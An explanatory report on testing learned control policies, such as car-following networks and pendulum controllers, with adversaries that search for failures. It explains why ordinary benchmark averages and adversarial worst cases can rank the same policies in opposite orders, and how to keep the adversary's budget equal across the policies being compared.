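# Comparing the robustness of learned control policies by adversarial testing

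## Policies, benchmark scores and adversaries

A learned control policy is a neural network that controls a machine by turning measurements into commands, often many times a second. Engineers use such networks to drive cars, keep legged robots walking and move robot arms, and they usually compare two networks by their average score over a set of ordinary test runs. Adversarial testing instead uses a search procedure, called the adversary, to look for disturbances that make each network fail, within limits that the tester sets. The tester then compares how badly the networks performed or how large a disturbance it took to make them fail. The two methods can rank the same networks differently.

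### A network that follows a car

The example used throughout is a simple task from Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden's *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020). In a simulation, a neural network controls a car following another on a straight highway and has to keep a headway of two seconds. Headway is the gap between the cars divided by the follower's speed. At 30 metres per second, two seconds is a gap of 60 metres. If the leader brakes and the gap shrinks to 45 metres before the follower slows down, the headway falls to 1.5 seconds.

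At each step, the network receives an observation and outputs an action. The observation here consists of four numbers: the controlled car's speed, its acceleration, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the headway. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes the action as a single number between −1 and 1, where positive values press the gas pedal and negative values press the brake. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Some policies give one action for each observation, while others give probabilities from which the computer draws the action. The simulator then moves both cars forward by 40 milliseconds and produces the next observation. A rollout is one run from a starting condition to the end of the task. In this example, it lasts five minutes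 (7,500 steps) or until the cars collide.

A formula turns each step into a reward. In the 2021 version of the task the reward is highest near a headway of two seconds and falls off on either side, with a small bonus while the headway moves toward the target and a penalty while it moves away. The return is the sum of the rewards in one rollout, and a nearly perfect drive collects about 7,500, or one point per step. Returns differ from rollout to rollout, because the road may be more or less slippery and the leader may drive differently. The expected return is the average over all this chance variation:

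J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at the n steps of a rollout, and E is the average over the rollouts that policy π can produce. During training, most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. Both car-following studies set γ to 0.99, so a reward four seconds ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Test scores usually omit this weighting.

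Most policies come from imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its actions match those of a human driver or other expert in recorded runs. Reinforcement learning lets the network act in the simulator and adjusts it by trial and error to increase the return. The method affects which situations the network encounters in training. The imitation-trained follower in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* (2021) learned only from expert driving that always kept the two-second headway, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes a network to the bad situations its own mistakes create.

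Testers cannot run every possible rollout, so they estimate J(π) from a sample. The average score is the mean return, or the share of successful runs, over a benchmark's ordinary test conditions. For the car follower, Kuutti and colleagues (2021) ran 120 five-minute scenarios, ten hours in all. The lead car drove at 17 to 40 metres per second with mild changes of speed, and braked hard about once an hour.

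Rare failures have little effect on an average of this kind. Suppose one follower drives all 120 scenarios perfectly, while another drives 119 perfectly and crashes halfway through the last. If the second follower loses only the rewards for the steps it did not drive, the mean returns are 7,500 and about 7,469, a difference of 0.4 percent. A tester who counted collisions separately would notice the crash, but only because it happened to occur within the ten hours.

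### The adversary and its budget

An adversary is a procedure or a second network that chooses disturbances to make the policy fail. In the car-following task, it drives the car in front. At each step it receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the speed difference and the headway, and it sets the leader's acceleration for the next step. The limits on these disturbances are the adversary's budget. Kuutti and colleagues kept the leader's acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared, and in one series of tests they also kept its speed between 17 and 30 metres per second, so that it would still drive like a plausible road user.

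Other adversaries falsify the observation without changing the surroundings. Their budget is usually a single number, ε. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, require that no number in the observation differ from its true value by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the network could receive a true headway of 1.9 seconds as anything from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds.

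Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π while adversary ν acts on it. The worst-case return is the lowest value that any adversary within the budget B could force:

W(π, B) = min J(π, ν), over all adversaries ν within B

The minimum covers every rule for choosing disturbances, including rules that react to the policy at each step, but not the simulator's randomness. The car-following simulator picks the road's friction at random before each rollout, and neither network can observe it, so the worst adversary is the one whose driving does the most harm on average over slippery and dry roads.

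Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as an infimum over a set of allowed environments in *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. An infimum is a minimum that also covers the case where returns come arbitrarily close to a lowest value without reaching it. Both this paper and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) place a maximum over policies in front of this quantity, because they describe how to train a robust policy. When comparing finished policies, the networks stay fixed, so only the inner minimum matters.

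With a budget of zero, the adversary can do nothing, so W equals the ordinary expected return. A larger budget allows every adversary that a smaller one does, so W can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. Eventually it falls for every policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) notes that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. If the leader could stop dead from highway speed 20 metres ahead, it would cause a crash with any follower, so a budget that large can't show which follower is better. Setting the budget too high is a greater danger in control than in image recognition, because disturbances compound along a run, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. A little braking now changes the gap and the follower's response, and therefore the situation in which the next disturbance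 arrives.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

W is defined by the worst of all adversaries, and no tester can try them all. Even if the leader had only two options at each step, full braking and full acceleration, a five-minute rollout would allow 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ different sequences, a number with 2,258 digits. Testers therefore search among adversaries and report the lowest return they find, called the found worst case.

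Any adversary ν′ within the budget gives J(π, ν′) ≥ W(π, B), because W is the minimum. If a search finds an adversary that reduces a policy's return to 400, the true worst case is 400 or lower. However, the tester estimates J(π, ν′) from a limited number of rollouts, so the estimate can be too low by chance. A collision that an adversary causes within its budget proves that the policy can fail, but such a collision may still exist when a search finds none.

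The worst case found by an attack can be far from the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests a policy that controls the walking of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Without disturbance, the policy earned an average return of 5,687. The strongest earlier attack on its observations reduced the return to 268, and the robot nearly stopped moving. A new attack with the same ε reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. Testing with only the earlier attacks would therefore have overstated the worst-case return by more than 1,000 points.

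Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a worst adversary of this kind exists for a fixed policy, because finding it is a reinforcement learning problem with the reward's sign reversed. They could solve that problem exactly in a small grid world. When the adversary has to be a neural network, training only approximates the solution, so they put the word "optimal" in quotation marks.

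Suppose the lowest return found by adversarial search is 700 for policy A and 400 for policy B. A may be more robust, or the search may have been worse at attacking A. Andam and colleagues warn that a policy can look robust because its attackers were badly tuned. A certified bound, which is a proven lower limit on a policy's return, would settle the comparison if A's were above 400, because B's true worst case is at most 400. Without such a bound, the ranking depends on the quality of the two searches.

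### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least three properties of a policy. The policy may tolerate random noise, meaning errors drawn from a fixed distribution that disturb its sensors or motors. It may tolerate conditions that differ from training, such as a heavier load or a smoother floor. Or it may tolerate disturbances chosen to make it perform badly, which is the property that adversarial testing measures.

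*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, gives examples of each kind. An example of the first is Gaussian noise on an observation. Examples of the second are a change in wind or friction, or a robot's torso length shifting from 0.3 to 0.5 between training and testing. The example of the third is a two-player game in which the opponent may report any false state within a prescribed set around the true one.

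The same quantity can be used in all three tests. A tester can draw the road friction at random for each rollout, fix it at 0.4, or search between 0.4 and 1.0 for the value at which the follower does worst. The search can't give a higher result than the other two tests if all three use the same range and the search is complete. A policy that withstands the worst value therefore also withstands random and fixed values from that range. But a policy that withstands random or fixed values can still fail at the worst one, often by a wide margin, as the results of Zhang and colleagues for four simulated robots show. Each figure is the mean return over 50 rollouts of a policy trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the random noise and the learned adversary had the same budget.

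| Robot | Numbers in the observation | Budget ε | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

The Ant policy lost about 7 percent of its return under random noise and all of it against the adversary. It would have looked the most robust of the four policies if tested only with random noise.

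A simple calculation explains part of the difference. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size. An adversary that knows the signs of the weights can shift every input by ε in the direction that moves the output the same way, which has d times the effect of shifting one input. Random errors mostly cancel because they point in both directions. If they are uniform between −ε and ε, their typical combined effect is √(d/3) times that of one full shift. The adversary's effect is therefore √(3d) times as large as that of the noise, or about 6 times for the 11 inputs of Hopper and about 18 times for the 111 inputs of Ant. Real networks are not weighted sums, and the calculation covers only a single step, but it shows why noise becomes a poorer substitute for an adversary as the number of inputs grows.

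The effect of a push also depends on the system's state at the time. Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to push a pole that a moving cart keeps upright. When the cart was moving fast and the pole stood vertical, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up further or drop the pole. A push the other way would have been less effective, since the cart could slow down. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* that forces drawn from a fixed distribution tend to miss the most effective push on a four-legged robot, because they take no account of its current state.

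How well a policy tolerates one kind of change is also a poor predictor of how well it tolerates another. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust training methods and found that methods did not reliably do best on the kind of change they were designed for. The ranking depended on the task, the kind of change and the specific disturbance. A claim that one policy is "more robust" than another therefore needs to state the disturbance, how it was chosen and the budget.

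### Early history

The idea of designing for the worst case is older than neural network control. Engineers who design a controller from a mathematical model know that the model is wrong somewhere, and the branch of control theory called H-infinity control treats the error as a disturbance from outside. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2000, with a journal version in 2005. They describe H-infinity control as a game. The controller picks commands u to make the following quantity small, and an opponent picks disturbances w to make it large:

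∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

Here z is the error that the controller should keep near zero, and γ is now a constant that scales the penalty for disturbances, not the weight given to later rewards. The opponent is penalized for the size of each disturbance instead of having a fixed budget in this report's sense, and a smaller γ reduces the penalty. If γ is too small, the game has no solution, much as a task becomes impossible when the budget is too large.

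Morimoto and Doya trained one controller in this way and another by standard reinforcement learning to swing up a simulated 1-kilogram pendulum. The standard controller needed fewer swings. When they tripled the weight and raised the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one failed. This is an early case in which the ranking of two policies reversed between tests, though it involved only one small task and neither test used an adversary.

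In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks trained by three different methods to play four Atari video games from screen images. They rescaled the brightness of each pixel to run from 0 to 1 and let the adversary change it by at most ε. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A standard 8-bit image cannot store so small a change, because its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. Networks trained by deep Q-learning, one of the three methods, seemed more fragile than the rest. However, the researchers used a fast approximate attack to save computation, so the result compares the training methods only under that attack and does not establish how badly each could do in the worst case.

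In the same year, Pinto and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that applied physical forces. It pushed on the feet or torso of simulated walking robots, and training alternated between improving the policy with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the policy fixed. The researchers reasoned that a wrong friction value acts like an extra force at the point of contact, so a policy that withstands hostile forces should also cope with changed conditions. When they altered mass and friction, the policies trained this way generally did better than those from standard training. They also froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The robust policies did better in this test too, but they had an advantage because they had trained against similar adversaries.

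Later attacks are much stronger than those of 2017, but researchers still freeze a policy and train an opponent against it. Kuutti and colleagues did this in 2020 with two car-following networks, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. The two networks ranked in the opposite order against the adversary from their order in the ordinary driving test.

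## Why ordinary tests and adversarial tests can rank policies in opposite orders

In the 2020 experiment of Kuutti and colleagues, the imitation network looked safer in ordinary driving but was far easier to crash.

### Two followers and two tests

The imitation network copied the simulator's built-in driver from two hours of recorded highway driving. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) trained the reinforcement-learning network for more than 200 simulated hours. The lead car in that training braked hard about once an hour. Crashes were rare, so the researchers stored the run-up to each one in a separate "trauma memory" and replayed them to the network.

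In the ordinary test, each network drove for ten hours behind a lead car with scripted manoeuvres, and neither collided. The imitation network's headway never fell below 1.738 seconds and its gap never fell below 23.8 metres. The reinforcement-learning network's minimums were 1.114 seconds and 7.8 metres. Kuutti and colleagues remark that these results would suggest the imitation network was safer.

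For the adversarial test, they replaced the scripted lead car with a network trained to make the follower crash. At each step this adversary received the reward

r = min(1/h, 100)

where h is the follower's headway in seconds. The reward is 0.5 at a headway of two seconds and 2 at half a second. The cap keeps it from growing without limit as the headway approaches zero. The limits on the leader's acceleration stayed the same throughout, while its permitted speed varied between four series of tests. In each series, the researchers trained five new adversaries against each follower for 2,500 rollouts apiece. The table gives averages over the five training runs.

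| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Collisions, imitation | Collisions, reinforcement learning | Rollouts until first collision, imitation | Rollouts until first collision, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0 | 563 | none |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 | 1,031 | 2,451 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 | 245 | none |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 | 579 | 922 |

In total, the imitation network collided in 11,227 of 50,000 rollouts (about 22 percent). The reinforcement-learning network collided in 16 of 50,000, and only when the leader could drive at up to 35 metres per second.

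### How the imitation network failed

Different adversaries used different tactics. One kept switching between high and low speed until the follower was close behind and accelerating hard, then braked fully. Another slowed down to bring the follower to a low speed, then accelerated to its maximum and braked when the follower sped up behind it.

Both tactics exploited the same flaw. Whenever its headway exceeded two seconds, the imitation network accelerated to close the gap, even if the leader was already braking. Suppose the follower is driving at 28 metres per second, 70 metres behind a leader that has slowed to 20 metres per second. The headway is 2.5 seconds, which is above the two-second target, but the gap is shrinking by 8 metres every second. The imitation network would accelerate in this situation, where a careful driver would brake.

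The difference in speed was one of the network's inputs, so the more likely cause is its training data. Recordings of a driver that always kept a two-second gap gave the network little training in what to do when a large gap is closing fast. *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* describes a rollout with this failure, in which the leader was braking hard and the imitation network continued to accelerate toward it.

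A crash counts against a follower only if a better follower could have avoided it. Kuutti and colleagues relied on the leader's limits to keep its driving plausible, and a rough calculation supports them. On the most slippery road in the tests, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the leader brakes at its limit of 6 metres per second squared until it reaches 12 metres per second, a follower that brakes fully at once loses about 14 metres of the gap before matching the leader's speed. One that reacts a second late loses about 32 metres. A follower that keeps its distance and matches the leader's speed can therefore avoid a collision in this case. The calculation does not cover every situation an adversary could create, and checking each collision would give stronger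 evidence. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024), a later car-following study, labels a collision unavoidable if the cars would touch within 0.2 seconds at their current closing speed.

### How much the reversal supports

The ordinary ranking in this experiment was weak. The two mean headways were 1.990 and 2.007 seconds, a difference of about half a metre at 30 metres per second. The reinforcement-learning network had the mean slightly nearer the target and the smaller maximum difference in speed from the leader, 7.9 against 8.9 metres per second. The imitation network looked safer only on the minimum headway and the minimum gap. Each minimum comes from a single moment among 900,000 simulated steps, and another ten hours with different random manoeuvres might have changed it. The two networks practically tied on average performance, so the adversary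 overturned a ranking based on the worst moments in a scripted sample.

The adversarial ranking is much firmer, since a ratio of 700 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning model is significantly more robust, which holds for the two networks they tested. This does not establish that reinforcement learning produces more robust policies than imitation, because they tested only one network of each kind and the two differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning network also received the car's acceleration as an input, had a memory of earlier steps, and learned from about a hundred times as many hours of driving, including emergency braking and replayed crashes.

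A later result suggests that imitation alone does not explain the original network's collisions. *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* includes a second network trained on the same two hours of recordings from the same driver. It outputs a probability distribution over pedal positions, and the testers applied the distribution's mean. New adversaries with the 12–30 speed range caused an average of 63 collisions in 2,500 rollouts with this network, compared with 800 for the original imitation network, almost 13 times as many.

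The collision counts also do not estimate how often either network would crash on a road, because ordinary drivers do not try to make the car behind them crash. The counts cover each adversary's entire training, from its first random driving to its final tactic, so an adversary that discovers the flaw early causes more collisions than one that discovers it late, even if both end up equally dangerous.

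The collision counts in the table depend on how well the adversary searched, as well as on the policy. Allowing the leader a wider range of speeds cannot weaken the worst possible attack, yet the imitation network collided 800 times when the leader could drive at 12 to 30 metres per second and only 644 times when it could drive at 12 to 35. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 35 also lowered the count when the minimum speed was 17. The wider range probably made the search harder. For the reinforcement-learning network in the 17–35 range, the first collision came on average after 2,451 of 2,500 rollouts, so training the adversary for longer might have produced more collisions.

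### Causes of rank reversal

An average weights each condition by how often it occurs, while an adversary looks for the most harmful condition, however rare. Suppose policy A earns d points more than policy B in ordinary conditions and L points less in one rare condition of probability p. A has the higher average when (1 − p)·d > p·L. With d = 10, L = 7,000 and p = 1/1,000, A leads by about 3 points on average. If the rare condition is the worst one for both policies, A's worst-case score is 7,000 points lower than B's.

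Ordinary scores also saturate when several policies do almost everything right in a benchmark's conditions, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, retrained the original imitation network against 5, 10, 25 or 50 adversaries at once, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. In ordinary driving, all four new versions matched the original to two decimal places, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds, a mean of 1.99 and no collisions. Against newly trained adversaries, they averaged 456, 224, 78 and 320 collisions respectively, compared with 800 for the original. Ranking the five by minimum gap in ordinary driving would have put the original first, by at most 24 centimetres, even though it had the most collisions against adversaries.

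A third cause is that the ordinary test can resemble the training data. *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* notes that the lead car's manoeuvres in the ordinary test were similar to those in the expert recordings. A network that reproduces the expert well in familiar situations will score well on such a test, however it behaves in unfamiliar ones. This favours policies trained by imitation in particular, since an expert's recordings contain few mistakes.

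The policy also affects which situations a test reaches. A follower that stays two seconds behind a gently driven car never meets a large gap that is closing fast, so the test doesn't measure its response to one. Random sampling is unlikely to produce a dangerous situation that requires a particular sequence of actions by the leader. The successful adversaries had to speed away, wait for the follower to accelerate and then brake. Their reward guided them toward that sequence, while a scripted leader would have performed it only by accident.

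These causes explain why an ordinary test can miss a difference between policies, but they do not fully explain why the fragile policy would score higher. If the ordinary scores are nearly tied, it can score higher by chance. It can also score higher because the same habit helps in one test and hurts in the other. The most robust network in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* had learned from the expert and from the last second before each of more than 11,000 collisions. It had no collisions against new adversaries, but its minimum headway in ordinary driving was only 1.13 seconds. The paper suggests that this network prioritized matching the leader's speed, while the original network prioritized the headway. Holding the headway tightly improves the minimum headway in gentle traffic but causes a crash when a leader exploits it. The 2020 reinforcement-learning network had a similar minimum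 of 1.11 seconds, which fits this explanation, although nobody has tested whether it drove the same way.

### Pendulum controllers that never settle

A flaw of this kind can exist without any opponent reacting to the policy. In 2023, Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied controllers that swing a pendulum up and balance it. Their adversary only chose the starting angle and speed. At each step the controller earns

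r = −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a²

where θ is the angle from upright, ω the speed of rotation and a the torque of the motor. The best possible return is zero. The researchers compared a deep neural network, a network with only 10 neurons that imitates it, and several short formulas. Engineers may prefer such formulas because a person can read them. One, from earlier work by other researchers, calculates the torque as

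a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

For the ordinary score, they averaged the return over 100 rollouts of 200 steps (ten seconds) each. They then used an evolutionary search to find the starting state with the lowest return over 1,000 steps. They also repeated the ordinary test in a slightly changed simulator that approximates the same physics. The original simulator updates the pendulum's speed and then moves the pendulum at the new speed, whereas the changed version moves it at the old speed.

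| Controller | Mean return | Mean return, changed simulator | Lowest return found, original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Earlier formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Two new formulas | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 (one of the two) |

The deep network and the earlier formula tie on the ordinary score, but the formula's worst known rollout is twice as bad. The means and the lowest returns come from rollouts of different lengths, so each can be compared only within its own column. But a balanced pendulum incurs almost no penalty per step, so the additional 800 steps barely lower the return unless the controller has failed to balance it.

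The return of −9,870 is less alarming than it looks, because a random start would almost never hit the exact state that produces it. This return equals 1,000 times −π², which is what a pendulum scores if it hangs straight down for the entire rollout. When the pendulum starts in that position without rotating, both new formulas give exactly zero torque, so it stays there.

Other failures do not depend on such a coincidence. The extended version of *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) lists a simpler formula that leaves the pendulum stuck when it starts 2.73 radians (about 156 degrees) from upright and is rotating slowly. After 1,000 steps in the training simulator, the return was −7,483. The pendulum gets stuck because the motor can only apply a torque a between −2 and 2. Its angular acceleration is 3a + 15 sin θ, so with a = −2 the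 two terms cancel at 2.73 radians, where sin θ = 0.4. The formula's output at that angle is beyond the motor's limit, so the torque stays at −2 and the pendulum rocks around the balance point without building up a swing.

### Proving that a bad trajectory exists

Rounding errors build up over a long simulation, so a computed failure could be an artefact. Cyranka and colleagues ruled this out with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a small interval certain to contain the exact value. They carried these intervals through each simulator step of a fixed-length rollout and obtained guaranteed limits on the return.

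A trajectory that repeats forever needs a different argument. The researchers collected the states of a suspected cycle in one long vector X. They defined a function G(X) that compares each state with the one the simulator would produce from its predecessor, and the first state with the successor of the last. G(X) is zero exactly when X is a true cycle. A numerical search supplies a candidate X̄ for which G is almost zero, and the proof shows that an exact solution lies nearby. It uses the map

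T(X) = X − A · G(X)

where A is an approximate inverse of DG(X̄), the matrix of G's derivatives at the candidate. Interval arithmetic gives upper bounds on three quantities:

- Y bounds the size of A · G(X̄), the correction that T makes to the candidate.
- Z₀ bounds the difference between A · DG(X̄) and the identity matrix, which measures the error in the approximate inverse.
- Z₂ bounds how much A · DG can change within a chosen distance r* of the candidate.

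If Z₀ + Z₂ is less than 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is at most r*, then T moves any two points in the neighbourhood closer together and keeps them inside it. Applying T repeatedly must then lead to a single point that T leaves unchanged, which is the exact cycle.

The researchers proved that the formula with a mean return of −207 has cycles in the simulator used to train it. In one of them, the pendulum passes the upright position and goes round again every 38 steps, or 1.9 seconds. The formula loses at least 0.18 points per step in this cycle, so its return falls without limit as the rollout gets longer. The proven cycles are stable, so a pendulum that starts close to one stays close to it. For the earlier formula, the researchers proved cycles only after changing the simulator's update rule or shortening its time step.

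Each proof places an upper bound on a controller's worst-case return, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary start leads to the bad trajectory. The search found no stable cycle for the deep network on the pendulum task, though it could have missed one.

### Reversals and agreements in the same data

Cyranka and colleagues write that their findings suggest mean return is not correlated with robustness. Their pendulum table supports a narrower claim, that mean returns don't show how far apart the controllers' lowest returns are. In the training simulator, the controllers rank in the same order by mean return as by the lowest return found: the deep network first, then the earlier formula, the 10-neuron network and the new formulas. But the first two differ by one point in mean return and by 447 in lowest return.

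A reversal does appear in the second task, in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole and keep it upright. Controllers receive a penalty that grows when the pole is down or when the cart or pole moves fast. When the simulator's update rule was changed from the one used in training, a 25-neuron network had a lower mean penalty than a formula (1,413 against 3,123), but its worst known rollout had a penalty of about 2.7 million, against 41,000 for the formula. Such large totals are possible only because the search let the cart run off the end of its track, where an ordinary rollout would have stopped. Under the original update rule, the network did better on both measures, so the adversarial ranking depended on which update rule the simulator used.

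In the ordinary tests, the small network's penalties had a standard deviation of 9,670, almost seven times their mean. One rollout with a penalty near 97,000 among 99 rollouts near 440 would produce both figures. A tester who looked at the individual rollouts as well as the mean would have had a reason to investigate before starting any adversarial search.

The two orders also agree in much of the car-following data. In *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, the original imitation network is the only clear exception among five. The other four rank almost the same way in both tests:

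| Follower | Minimum headway, ordinary test (s) | Collisions, ordinary test | Average collisions against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation network | 1.74 | 0 | 800 |
| Trained on expert and collision data | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| The same network with randomly drawn actions | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Second imitation network | 0.00 | 1 | 63 |
| Trained on both data sets without separating safe from unsafe actions | 0.00 | 2 | 51 |

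An ordinary test can expose a bad policy as clearly as an adversarial test can. One version in *ARC*, trained against a single adversary that never changed its tactics, crashed 55 times in the 120 ordinary scenarios and in 2,490 of 2,500 rollouts against new adversaries. Another version, trained against the same kind of fixed adversary but without the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, never crashed against new adversaries. It avoided crashes by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car it was supposed to follow, with a mean headway of 21 seconds. It would have ranked first in the adversarial test on collisions alone, and only the headway figures from the ordinary test show that it had stopped doing the task.

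## Deciding what the adversary may change

Before searching for failures, a tester has to decide what the adversary may change, by how much, and which failures count against a policy. These rules must be the same for every policy. Kuutti and colleagues let the adversary drive the lead car within the same limits against both followers. Other tasks involve more choices, and some of those choices favour one policy by accident.

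### Where a disturbance can enter

An adversary can act through six main channels:

| Channel | Example | Real hazard | Comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The speed sensor reads 2 m/s too high | Noise, poor calibration, a dirty camera, deliberate deception | Policies that rely on the same sensors |
| Actions | The brakes deliver 80 percent of the commanded force | Worn, weak or delayed motors and brakes | Policies that command the same machine |
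| Forces and physical parameters | A push on a walking robot, or a slippery floor | Wind, currents, heavy loads, errors in the simulator | Policies trained in simulation for a real machine |
| Other road users or agents | The car in front brakes | Mistakes and aggression by others | Policies that share a road or workspace, even if their sensors differ |
| Starting conditions | A robot's hand starts in the wrong place | Imprecise placement, interrupted tasks | Any controllers, including simple formulas |
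| Instructions | The same request in other words | Unusual phrasing, malicious text | Policies that take written or spoken commands |

Gu and colleagues also include false rewards. These matter only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses rewards.

A policy can withstand changes to one channel and fail completely under changes to another. *WasserMan* (Belov, Erkhov and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated underwater robots on tasks such as grasping a hatch and pulling it open. Three networks learned to open the hatch by imitating demonstrations in which it was always in the same place. Across all three networks, the robot opened the hatch in all 90 rollouts against a current of 0.2 metres per second, but in none of 90 when the hatch was placed 4 centimetres to one side.

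Results from different channels are best reported separately, since an average across channels depends on how many tests each one has. The robot-arm benchmark in *RobustVLA* (2025) has five disturbances to observations and three to actions, so a plain average would give observations more weight.

A disturbance must also leave the task unchanged. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, the adversary can falsify the observed positions of the hands and keys but not the fingering that the policy is supposed to play. If the adversary can reword instructions, it must preserve their meaning, because a policy that obeys a request with a changed meaning has not failed. Limiting the number of changed words does not ensure this, since adding "not" can reverse a request. It is safer to restrict the adversary to a fixed list of rewordings that people have checked.

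### Making the rules equal

The adversary's budget should be set in physical units, because networks usually receive scaled inputs and the scaling can differ between policies. Suppose network A divides speed by 10 metres per second and network B divides it by 5. A budget of 0.1 in scaled units lets the adversary falsify A's speed by 1 metre per second but B's by only 0.5. B may look more robust because it faced half the disturbance. This mistake is easy to make, since training programs often scale each input by how much it varied in that policy's own training runs.

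Limits on timing should be in seconds for the same reason. If the adversary may choose a new disturbance each time the policy acts, it gets 50 percent more choices against a policy that acts 30 times a second than against one that acts 20 times a second. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write their rules in metres and seconds. One rule requires the lead car to brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for one second, whatever the simulator's step length.

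The adversary should disturb the sensors rather than the numbers that enter the network. Suppose one follower receives speed and gap, while another receives speed and headway, calculated from the same two sensors. The true speed is 30 metres per second and the gap is 60 metres. If the speed sensor reads 33, the first network receives 33 and 60, and the second receives 33 and a headway of 1.82 seconds, so both face the same fault. An adversary that changed the network inputs directly could give the second network a speed of 33 and a headway of 2.2 seconds, a combination that this sensor fault cannot produce.

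An attack on a network input doesn't affect a policy that doesn't use that input. In the 2020 car-following experiment, only the reinforcement-learning network received the car's acceleration, so a false acceleration value could have harmed only that network. Ignoring a sensor is an advantage if the sensor is likely to fail, but the policy also loses the information the sensor could have provided.

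Belov and colleagues gave each underwater robot the current camera images of another robot doing the same task in a parallel simulation, and the hatch policy still succeeded in all 90 rollouts. The policy would look perfectly robust if swapping images were the only test. But it failed every rollout in which the hatch had moved, a change that only the camera could detect. It did make some use of the camera, since it also failed every time the image stayed frozen at the first frame. A fair test therefore disturbs every sensor that any of the policies uses, and also changes the conditions those sensors are meant to detect.

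Finally, the adversary needs equal knowledge of each policy. An adversary that can read a network's weights can calculate which small disturbance changes the output most, while one that can't has to experiment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that attack success rates are not comparable when attackers differ in their access or goals. If the tester cannot inspect the internals of one of the policies, the main comparison should limit the adversary to trial runs against all of them. An attack that uses one network's weights may reveal further failures, but its result does not belong in the same ranking.

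### Checking that a failure was avoidable

In simple cases, a calculation shows whether a better controller could have avoided a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a stop. If both cars brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, so the gap shrinks only because the follower starts braking later. A half-second delay shrinks the gap by 15 metres, to 45, so a crash would be the follower's fault.

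If the follower brakes less hard than the leader, the gap shrinks by

vτ + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b)

where v is the initial speed of both cars, τ the follower's delay, a its deceleration and b the leader's. With a = 3.9 and b = 6 metres per second squared, a follower that reacts after half a second loses 55 metres and just avoids the crash. One that reacts after a full second would need 70 metres, which is more than it has. Whether the crash was avoidable then depends on the reaction time that the tester assumes.

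*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) applies a rougher rule to more complicated traffic. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At 30 metres per second, this distance is 70.7 metres. The formula is too lenient on the tested car because it ignores the distance a moving leader still covers, but too strict because it allows no reaction time. *Teach-to-Crash* therefore treats the result as weak evidence.

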